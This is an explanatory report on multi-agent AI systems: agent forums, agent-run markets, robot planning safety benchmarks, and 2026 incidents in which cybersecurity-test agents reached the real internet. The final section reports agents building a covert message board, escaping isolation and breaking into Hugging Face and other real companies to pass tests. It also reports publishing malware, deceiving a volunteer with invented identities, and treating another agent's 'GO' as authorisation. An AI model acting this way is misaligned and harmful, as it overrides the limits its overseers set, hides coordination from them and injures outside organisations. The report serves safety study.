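| Regular (CoV below 0.5) | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| In between | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Irregular (CoV above 1) | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | n/a | 82.4% |

Li also traced six topics that made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly regular account, and three began with irregular ones. The anti-human manifestos began with an account in the middle group. Their share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after a shutdown in early February, when owners had to log their agents in again. Li concludes that people were probably behind the manifestos. Four accounts, apparently run by coordinated scripts, wrote about 32 percent of the comments Li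 collected from the early period, almost all on one day.

*Autoreflection* (2026) agrees that regular timing is good evidence of automation, but argues that irregular timing doesn't prove a person was involved. An agent's timing may be irregular because it answers a mention, retries after an error or stops when its owner's laptop is off. The 54.8 percent could therefore include many agents that nobody was prompting. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, and relied mainly on the shutdown. But Li is inconsistent about which accounts returned first afterward. In one passage it was the irregular accounts, because people had to log them in, and in another it was the regular accounts, because they didn't need people to log them in.

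Posting on a regular schedule doesn't prove that an agent is acting independently either. An agent's owner writes the file that describes its personality, and Moltbook's instructions suggest topics, such as something the agent has helped "your human" with. An agent that posts about its human every four hours may be following both the file and the instructions. So agents probably wrote many of the posts, and people probably started several of the most famous topics, but nobody can give a reliable percentage for either.

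### Agents that trade with real money

Authorship is much clearer in commercial trials where one company runs all the agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the company's chat system without consulting them. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

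Anthropic ran three more copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a sizeable difference when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

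The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, so an operator who waited for complaints would miss this kind of harm. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the simulator could calculate what each purchase was worth to the customer. In a real market nobody knows that value, and Anthropic found the gap only by running the market several times. The participants were coworkers who had volunteered, so the trial is weak evidence of how agents would cope with fraud.

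Anthropic's office shop had more troublesome customers, because employees enjoyed trying to trick it. In its second phase, the shop opened branches in New York and London and had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic gives most of the credit to better tools and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times, and little to the chief executive agent, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. That agent was a poor check on the shopkeeper, as in a debate between copies of one model, because both ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it.

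Agents may have improved since. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from the company that ran the shop with Anthropic, stated that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. In June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could run the vending business much better than its agent. Petersson has an interest in saying so. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes another Andon shop, where an agent with a larger job hired staff but still made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders.

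### Who is responsible?

A customer with a complaint about the office shop could go to Anthropic. Responsibility for Ash's false accusation is harder to assign. The researcher who posed as the owner started it, but the owner had let Ash email anyone, OpenClaw's developers hadn't required proof of identity, and Moonshot AI had supplied a model that acted on the story. If another agent had repeated the accusation, that agent's owner would be involved too. *Agents of Chaos* lists similar parties who might be responsible for the erased email setup but doesn't choose between them, noting that blame raises different questions in psychology, philosophy and law.

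It seems fairer to divide responsibility for an agent's actions according to what each party could have prevented than to hold the owner responsible for everything. A deliberate attacker would still be responsible for the attack. Owners decide to use an agent, set its permissions and can switch it off, and they might be careless if someone else were held liable. But they can't inspect or repair everything their agents depend on. In one case, Moonshot AI's service repeatedly cut off an agent's answers about politically sensitive subjects and gave only "unknown error" as the reason. If owners carried all the responsibility, developers and model providers would have less incentive to fix faults that only they can fix.

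Even a fair rule is of little use if nobody can find an agent's owner, and Moltbook lets agents register without linking to one. There may also be nobody in a position to stop the damage. Suppose the warehouse's order agent reads a false warning of a shortage on the forum and orders 400 boxes. The warehouse can restrict its agent but can't delete the post. The forum can delete the post but can't cancel the order, and the supplier, which can cancel it, has no reason to think it's a mistake. *Agents of Chaos* discusses proposals for IDs that link each agent to a person, and for shared systems to report incidents and undo actions. Anthropic writes that the legal and policy frameworks needed for agents that trade on people's behalf don't yet exist.

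Agents on live systems can harm people who never agreed to take part. Ash published a document naming six researchers without asking them, and Moltbook's faulty database exposed tens of thousands of email addresses. Those people had at least some connection with the agents, but someone named in a false accusation might have none. Consent can also be incomplete. The participants in Project Deal agreed to let agents trade for them, but didn't know that some of them would get a weaker agent in the parallel markets. That did little harm, because only the deals from an all-Opus market counted. But an owner who connects an agent to a mailbox also exposes everyone who has written to it, usually without their consent.

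### What the logs leave out

A simulator can record what each agent saw, what it did and what changed. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used one to test agents for food delivery, local shops and travel booking. A language model and two people checked the full sequence of actions in each of 750 tasks against written safety rules. From these checks, the researchers estimated that attacks succeeded between 25 and 60 percent of the time, depending on the agent. They also repeated the delivery tasks with a different model playing the customer, and the agents' ranking hardly changed. Nobody can repeat the two weeks of *Agents of Chaos* this way, because the participants would remember what happened.

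Logs from live systems contain messages and commands, but often not what caused them. In *Agents of Chaos*, a person stepped in every few messages to keep two agents talking. An owner saw only that the agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and shut one of them down. On Moltbook, 39 percent of the comments that Li collected had no author's name. Posts can also disappear. Another agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password, but that post is gone. A log from Ash's machine would show that Ash had erased its email setup, but not that the secret email was still on the provider's server.

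Causes are also harder to find when nobody can change one thing and run the system again. Anti-human posts became rarer after Moltbook's shutdown, but the security rules had changed too, and many accounts never came back. In a simulator, researchers could restart the forum and change only the logins.

But a simulator can record only the kinds of events its makers allowed for, and few would have thought to include a ban on onion contracts or an agent that lists others as criminals. Live trials are useful for finding unexpected failures, which researchers can then recreate in a simulator to measure how often they happen. In its own live system, the warehouse should save every prompt the order agent receives, with the sender's verified identity, and compare the agent's reports with the supplier's confirmations.

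## What changes when the agents control machines?

Unlike an agent that only places orders, an agent that directs machines can injure people. It also often relies on cameras and other sensors, whose readings may be wrong. The language model usually chooses steps such as "pick up the box", and conventional software turns each step into movements. A program can therefore inspect each step before any machine moves.

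### How robot arms agree on a plan

Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, gave each robot its own GPT-4 agent and let the agents plan together. In one task, two robots on opposite sides of a table make a sandwich. Each can reach only the ingredients on its own side, and they have to stack them in the right order. A round goes like this:

1. Each agent receives a prompt describing the task, the earlier rounds, and what its own robot can see and do.
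2. The agents talk. Once they have all spoken, any of them can end the discussion by proposing a step for every robot, such as one adding the cheese while the other waits.
3. A program runs up to five checks. It looks at the proposal's format, then at whether the steps obey the task's rules, whether each arm can reach its target, and whether the arms would collide with anything there. If the proposal includes a path, it also checks the points along the way.
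4. If a check fails, the program adds the reason to every agent's prompt and the agents talk again. After a set number of failed attempts, the round ends and no robot moves.
5. If the proposal passes, a motion planner works out paths for all the arms together, and the robots follow them.

The reach check uses inverse kinematics, which computes the joint angles that would put the gripper at a given position. If no such angles exist, the target is out of reach.

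Mandi and colleagues ran six simulated tasks 20 times each. The full procedure succeeded in 75 percent of runs on average. When the program rejected bad plans without telling the agents why, the average fell to 56 percent, even though those runs could last twice as long. The success rate on the sandwich task fell from 80 to 35 percent. A single planner that saw everything and directed all the robots averaged 81 percent, but it did worse than the agents that talked to each other at sorting cubes, where it made mistakes trying to satisfy every robot's limits at once.

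### What the checks cannot catch

The program checks each plan against its own description of the scene, so a bad plan can pass if the description is wrong. In the simulated tasks, the description was always right. In a real-world trial, Mandi and colleagues had one robot arm sort blocks with a person, while an image-recognition model described the table. The runs succeeded 17 times out of 20 when the person corrected mistakes in the description and in the robot's replies, and 13 times out of 20 when the person let them stand. Most of the problems came from misidentified objects.

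The checks also stop once the arms start moving. The arms follow their paths without adjusting to what happens on the way, and the agents' simplified description of the scene gives them little chance of noticing or fixing an error such as a slipping cup.

A plan can be feasible and still dangerous. Suppose a dispatcher tells an arm to put cleaning fluid down beside a hot heater. The arm can reach the spot and nothing is in the way, so the plan passes every check unless someone has written a rule about heaters.

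Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured how often models propose dangerous plans. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 written planning problems. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can do this by leaving the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer. The model is told that the child is there, but not which actions are dangerous.

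A program keeps a danger count *d*, which starts at zero. If action *i* meets its hidden danger condition, then

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ,

where δ is the amount of danger that the action adds. Otherwise the count stays the same. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with *d* still at zero. Because the verdict follows from fixed rules, it doesn't depend on another model's opinion.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues gave 23 models the 1,044 hardest problems. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of them, but its plans were dangerous for 28.3 percent. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points and the share of plans that avoided danger by only 4.5. If *F* is the share of plans that work and *A* is the share that avoid danger, whether or not they work, then the share that do both is close to

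S ≈ F × A.

The share of plans that work and are dangerous is therefore about *F* × (1 − *A*). This is about 0.3 percent for the smallest Llama model, with *F* at 0.5 percent and *A* at 41.4 percent, and about 25 percent for the largest, with *F* at 52.5 percent and *A* at 52 percent. The largest model avoids danger slightly more often, but it produces many more dangerous plans that the robot can carry out.

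Zhang, Qu and colleagues picked the 1,044 problems because other models had struggled with them, and the dangers include oversalting a dish and interrupting a church service. These figures therefore don't mean that a robot would injure someone in a quarter of its jobs. Better training may help more than model size does. Three proprietary reasoning models from 2025 avoided danger 71 to 81 percent of the time, while no open model exceeded 57 percent.

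### One hazard, four chances to miss it

*SafeMind* (2025) divides a robot agent's reasoning into four stages: understanding the task, perceiving the scene, planning, and choosing individual actions. An agent told to quickly clear a shelf where a box is leaking cleaning fluid next to a heater could fail at any of these stages. It may not consider that some boxes need special care. It may overlook the leak in the camera image. It may see the leak but plan to drag the box past the heater before switching the heater off. Or it may plan the steps correctly but schedule the move before the heater has cooled.

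The benchmark tests each stage with its own kind of task, using 5,558 pairs of a written instruction and a computer-generated picture. A GPT-4 judge decides whether the agent's list of actions is safe. The table shows how often GPT-4o's lists were judged safe, first when it worked alone and then inside an agent that checks the task, the plan and the actions for safety.

| Stage | Example | GPT-4o alone | With safety checks |
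|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | Pour hot water near a dog | 10.3% | 58.1% |
| Perceiving the scene | Turn on a microwave that has a cat in it | 19.1% | 72.8% |
| Planning | Fill a pot before turning on the stove, although the instruction doesn't give the order | 61.1% | 78.5% |
| Choosing actions | Add oil within two steps of turning on the stove, as instructed | 89.7% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o mostly followed a safety rule when the instruction included it, but mostly missed dangers it had to notice on its own. The stages aren't equally hard, though, because only the last kind of task spells out the rule. The checks may also help less elsewhere, because the agent looked up safety facts drawn from 300 of the benchmark's own tasks and was tested on the rest. No robot moved during the test, so the fourth stage covers the choice of actions but not slips and collisions while a machine carries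 them out.

### Noticing a hazard and acting on it

An agent may know that something is dangerous and carry on regardless. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for this in *SafetyALFRED*, using simulated kitchens with hazards such as a phone in the sink. Each model acted both as an inspector, which had to name any hazard in a scene, and as the robot, which chose the next action in a chore and had to remove any hazard before continuing.

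Given a text description along with the picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5 percent of the hazards in a sample of 100 examples but removed only 60.1 percent. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model, named 60.8 percent and removed 12.3 percent. General trouble with planning doesn't explain the gap, because another open model, Qwen 3 VL 32B, chose the expected action 80.7 percent of the time when there was no hazard and 19.7 percent when there was one. Most of the wrong actions continued the chore.

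The scoring probably makes the gap look larger than it is. A model acting as the robot had to choose the one expected action immediately and label its purpose as removing a hazard, so a model that would have dealt with the problem one step later scored nothing. When acting as inspectors, nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the safe scenes, which suggests that some of their correct answers came from a tendency to report hazards whether or not there were any. But the models saw the correct earlier actions at every step, whereas a real robot would have to get those right by itself. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues therefore expect the gap to be wider in real homes.

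Giving the two roles to separate agents and passing the inspector's findings to the robot raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's removal rate from 19.7 to 32.5 percent. But its rate for fire hazards, which it had handled best on its own, fell from 71.2 to 43.7 percent.

In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a simulated arm had to cut a banana that lay near a human hand, and it could call for help to have the hand moved. GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs but never called for help, and every run ended unsafe. The larger GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, called for help in 88 runs, and finished 80 of them safely.

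In another task, a power strip lay near a plant that needed watering. GPT-4o mini recognised the electrical hazard in all 100 runs, but in 52 of them it first planned to put the strip somewhere safe without picking it up. Checks like those in RoCo could catch this mistake because the plan is impossible, but they would not catch the banana plan, which the arm could carry out.

Across four tasks, a prompt that stressed avoiding the risk raised the share of GPT-4o's runs that ended safely from 66 to 73 percent, but it cut the share that ended safely with the job done from 59 to 21 percent. A test that counted only safe endings would show an improvement, yet a warehouse might well remove the warning if its robots left so many jobs unfinished.

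All these rates come from simulation. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also used two real arms, one at a time. A language model planned the actions of one arm, which moved a power strip before watering a plant and also handled a microwave container. The other arm ran without a language model, using policies learned from recorded demonstrations. Its tasks included stopping a knife operation, and the researchers gave it a prop knife and a disconnected power strip. The trials show that a robot can carry out such sequences, but they don't measure how often it would succeed.

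### What several machines add

Collisions are harder to rule out with more machines because the number of possible arrangements multiplies. If each of a robot arm's seven joints could take ten positions, the arm would have 10⁷ possible arrangements. Two such arms would have 10¹⁴, too many to check one by one, so motion planners check only a sample.

**Robots may also have conflicting views of one scene.** In half of Mandi and colleagues' tasks, each agent saw only part of the scene and had to ask the others about the rest. Having different views can protect a group if a second robot notices the first one's mistake. But a robot that relies on another's report has no view of its own to check it against.

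Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, simulated a rescue in which a drone finds a victim and a rover drives to the reported position. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, planned for both robots. The researchers varied what the model knew and whether a program with fixed rules could refuse its commands. Eight of the 20 scenarios contained a deliberate fault, such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position from the drone.

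| Setup | Commands wrongly sent to robots | Faults blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model has no list of the robots' skills | 53% | 0 of 8 |
| Model has the list | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| Model also has the mission's rules in its prompt | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| A program enforces the same rules | 0% | 8 of 8 |

When the drone's position was corrupted, a model without enforcement would estimate the position from the surrounding text and send the rover's command anyway. The program did not send the command because it had no valid position. When the rules were only in the prompt, six of the eight faulty commands made a robot move. In the out-of-bounds cases, the rover kept heading for its invalid destination until a five-minute limit ended the mission.

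Liu and colleagues chose faults that broke rules the program checks, which helps explain the perfect score. The program would not detect a poor grip on a box. But the experiment does show that writing a rule in a prompt is a weak substitute for enforcing it. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a test where software stood in for a humanoid robot and a robot dog. They sent identical plans through both arrangements, and the share of wrongly sent steps fell from 9 of 35 to none.

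Giving the planner more information sometimes made its mistakes harder to detect. Liu and colleagues asked for a cube to be delivered to the rooftop helipad, a location the system had no record of. The planner without a list of skills made up a skill that didn't exist, which any check would reject. The planner with the most information replaced the helipad with a real drop-off point without reporting the change. The program caught the substitution only because one of its rules forbids changing a destination the user named.

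**A compromised robot can mislead the rest.** *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.5 percent of 832 unsafe events in simulated teams came through messages that robots forwarded to one another. The program that enforces the rules should therefore apply them equally to every command, whether the idea came from a person, a dispatcher or another robot.

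**Delay** matters more for machines than for email. Planning took an average of 3 seconds in Liu and colleagues' full rescue system. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at *v* = 1.5 metres per second and can brake at *b* = 1.5 metres per second squared. If it starts braking *t* seconds after a person steps out, it stops after

D = vt + v² / 2b.

The robot stops within 0.9 metres when a sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds, but travels 5.25 metres before stopping if it waits 3 seconds for a language model. The scene can also change while the agents are talking, so a path that was clear when they proposed it may be blocked by the time the robots move. Liu and colleagues' program therefore checks each step again immediately before sending it.

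### How much of this happened on real robots?

The studies described here rarely used real machines. Only two of the multi-robot tests from 2025 and 2026 did, both for small demonstrations. One tested the warehouse planner PIP-LLM, and the other used Liu and colleagues' humanoid and robot dog. Liu and colleagues ran two trials, and only one needed both robots. In that trial, the humanoid put a cube on the dog's back, and the dog carried it across the room. Huang and colleagues used only simulation. The single-robot studies used real machines just as rarely.

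| Study | Where the main results come from | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Mandi and colleagues | Six simulated tasks | One arm with a person, 40 runs |
| *SafeMind* | Written instructions and generated pictures | None |
| Zhang, Qu and colleagues | Written planning problems | None |
| Torres-Fonseca and colleagues | Kitchen scenes rendered in advance | None |
| Zhang, Dong and colleagues | One simulated arm | Demonstrations with single arms |
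| Liu and colleagues | Simulated drone and rover, stand-ins for two other robots | Two trials, one with two robots |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated teams | None |

Simulators leave out much of what makes real robots fail, such as the misidentified objects in Mandi and colleagues' real-world trial. *SafeMind* criticises two household simulators in which objects can float in mid-air. *ResponsibleRobotBench* simulates liquids as particles and an electrical hazard as a rule about where the power strip may be, so nothing can get damaged. Such a simulator can show that a model failed to move the strip, but not how bad the result would be.

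Real robots could do better or worse than these tests suggest. Zhang, Qu and colleagues argue that the failure rates they measured are a lower bound, because a model that plans dangerously with a complete and unambiguous description is unlikely to do better with a camera. This is plausible for plans, although a picture may contain cues that a written problem omits. But the argument doesn't extend to injuries, since a real machine may have safeguards that stop it before a bad plan hurts anyone.

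### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

An emergency stop halts a machine when someone presses a button. A force limit makes an arm stop or give way when it pushes too hard against something. Neither takes the agents' messages as input, so a persuasive message can't keep either from working.

Other safeguards sit in the software that controls movement. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security problems and defences, describes two. The first calculates a reachable set, meaning all the states a robot could get into after an action, and rejects the action if any of them is unsafe. The second uses a control barrier function, which changes the robot's commands as little as possible while keeping it out of danger. For example, let *h* be the robot's distance from a person minus a required gap of 1 metre. The controller then enforces

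dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a constant that the engineers choose. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 3 metres away, at 0.5 from 1.5 metres away, and not at all from 1 metre away. The language model can still decide where the robot goes, but it can't make the robot rush at someone. The guarantee is only as good as the sensor that measures the distance.

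Industrial safety standards apply to machines whether or not a language model directs them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues cite ISO 12100, which gives principles for finding hazards and reducing risks, and ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a control system that perform safety functions. A language model is poorly suited to performing those functions because its response can change with the wording of a prompt. Conventional controls can also fail, as the collision and fire at the Ocado warehouse showed.

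These safeguards respond to distances, speeds and forces, so they would not stop a robot from gently putting a knife down beside a child. Preventing that requires a safeguard that takes into account what the object is. One approach is to turn safety instructions into formal rules that the planner can't break. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes an earlier system of this type, SELP, whose plans for simulated drones were safe 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-4 without the rules. But someone has to write a specification for each task.

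Another approach is to have a second model check each action. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge from a picture whether a proposed action is risky. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, while moving the strip away is not. They report results comparable to GPT-5.1's, with fewer false alarms. Such a checker can recognise dangers that nobody listed in advance, but it can also misread a picture, so it is best used in addition to the physical safeguards.

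Automated laboratories need both kinds of protection. An arm that pours the wrong chemical can cause a violent reaction even if it moves slowly and touches nobody. *ResponsibleRobotBench* includes five requests that a robot should refuse, one of which is to mix incompatible chemicals. Across all five, 83 percent of GPT-4o's runs ended safely, compared with 41 percent of Qwen 72B's. A program with a list of forbidden mixtures could block the mixing request whichever model was in charge, as long as the list was complete and the bottles were labeled correctly.

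## What happened when test environments were connected to the real world?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target belongs to nobody, so the exercise is a simulated world. But an agent that can attack a practice computer can also attack a real one. Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure its full abilities, and the main protection for everyone else is then the test's isolation from real systems.

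Each organisation lacked that protection for a different reason. OpenAI's agents broke through it, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left the test machines online. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately left the connection open so that agents could download tools.

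| Tester | What the testers told the agents | What was true | Outside effect | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To solve each task by one specified route. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline. | The agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. | They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and took some private data. | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI got an alert on July 19 and made the connection on July 20. |
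| Anthropic | That they were in a simulation without internet access | The internet was open by mistake. | They broke into several organisations' systems, and 15 real computers ran a malicious program that one agent had published. | Anthropic found three incidents on July 24, in a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement, and a fourth in August. |
| AISI | To solve the challenge. The instructions didn't forbid acting against outsiders. | The internet was open on purpose. | They took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. AISI has found no resulting harm. | AISI's security team noticed on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. |

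### How separate runs became a group

OpenAI gave each agent its own virtual machine and, in most tests, no way to contact the others. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal service that supplied it. On May 12, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note there asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By late May, some had reached the internet through a flaw in the service and were sharing what they knew.

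In terms of the formal description, OpenAI had planned thousands of single-agent games. But the service was part of the state *S* that every agent could read and change, so in practice the agents were all in the same game, which nobody had tested because nobody knew it existed.

OpenAI had several chances to discover the agents' message board. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were using the service to exchange messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages as a side effect, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

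Agents had a new message board running by the next day. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents during the weeks when the first board was in use. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of teaching agents to cooperate through an approved tool, and that training then rewarded them for cooperating without one, an effect that erasing the messages could not undo.

Three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then examined the period up to July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files,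 and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their scores.

The board allowed work to outlast the agent that did it. The agent that first asked for help later passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had taken on work that came from it, directly or through other agents. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the service.

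Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest of the group. When one hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise. A test of a single agent could not have revealed this behaviour, because there would have been no other agents to help.

Messages could also weaken an agent's restraint. One agent recognised that its next step would affect a real company's systems without permission, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no person had given any. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined in. We can't conclude that messages would persuade 90 percent of agents in general, because many of these agents had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

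Some agents refused to take part. A few called the attack unethical and left the board, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. In a test of a single agent, a refusal would have ended the attack, but here hundreds of other agents carried on when one refused.

Agents in the group overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

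Wijk and colleagues' counts are more reliable than their explanation of why the agents acted as they did. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not question the main model. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, which were very long. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. The main model, which ran about 95 percent of the agents involved, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never meant to release. A group of AI agents built as ordinary office assistants might behave quite differently.

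### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones therefore came up about 47 times as often as the rest:

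(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An agent with an unsolvable task can't finish it and stop, so it keeps searching until its budget runs out, and some budgets lasted for days. OpenAI found that the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the board. Many agents were stuck at the same time, so each had a reason to ask for help and found others with the same problem.

A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, can't be broken into by the route the instructions require. That is more than the 198 tasks that no model solved, perhaps because models sometimes reached a correct answer by another route.

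But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly among even 20,000 of them, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, nearly four times the number that used the board. Many may have run out of time before they found the board, but having an unsolved task didn't lead every agent to join it. In AISI's test, a mistake in some prompts made agents believe there was no permitted solution, but agents also acted against outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed.

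### Anthropic's agents worked alone

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and four different models. Anthropic's later assessment found that every agent worked alone and that none tried to coordinate with another. The harm was still real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs of one exercise, attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
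- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, before the registry's own security software removed it. The agent then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
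- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and went on to break into outside systems.

So an agent can cause outside effects without being part of a group. In the four separate Opus 4.7 runs, copies of the model encountered the same misleading name, made the same mistake and attacked the same company. An outsider watching the company's network might reasonably have suspected a coordinated campaign. This is another case of correlated errors, which closing every channel between agents would not prevent.

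Almost nobody noticed these attacks at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't detected them, and the earliest incident, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

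### Notes on a public website

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 used several invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI says this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

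One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Its notes explained how to reuse accounts and materials it had left there, and later agents found and used them. None of these agents broke out of its virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems. They were able to communicate because they could all write to the same website.

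OpenAI could shut down the service where its agents had met, but AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what the agents had left behind. The warehouse would have the same problem if it tested its two dispatchers on separate computers but let both post comments on a supplier's public website. Either dispatcher could leave instructions for the other there, and the warehouse might never think to check the comments.

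Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is large, but the Mythos runs weren't independent, because one agent's notes could influence the next agent's behaviour. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so the total might have been much lower if that agent had behaved differently.

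### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There are good reasons to think the main fault did lie in how people had built and run the tests. The agents had false information about the internet and an instruction to attack, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. If the tests had been as isolated as Anthropic thought, none of the attacks could have reached a real company.

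After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the harness and instructions OpenAI uses for customers.

But agents in similar positions behaved differently, which a faulty test doesn't explain. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued in all four runs, while the research model stopped once it recognised the same thing. Some of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and did it anyway, while others refused. OpenAI hadn't told its agents that Hugging Face was part of a simulation, so they had less excuse than Anthropic's agents. The agent in AISI's test deceived a volunteer without being told to.

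Anthropic has since changed its account. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its operational security and two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the agent continue. The second was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The later assessment went further and concluded that the models had leaned towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

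Anthropic also became less optimistic. In July it had pointed out that its most recent model was the one that stopped. When it later reran that model from points within the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. Anthropic still maintains that the agents had no goals beyond their assigned tasks and that the incidents were more serious cases of known faults, not a new kind of misalignment.

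The revised account is more convincing, partly because the company had little to gain from finding fault with its own models. It also fits the evidence that both the setup and the model matter. OpenAI found that changing the setup while keeping the same model makes a large difference, and newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in a simulated replay. An open connection allowed an agent to reach a real company, but the agent's tendencies help explain why it attacked.

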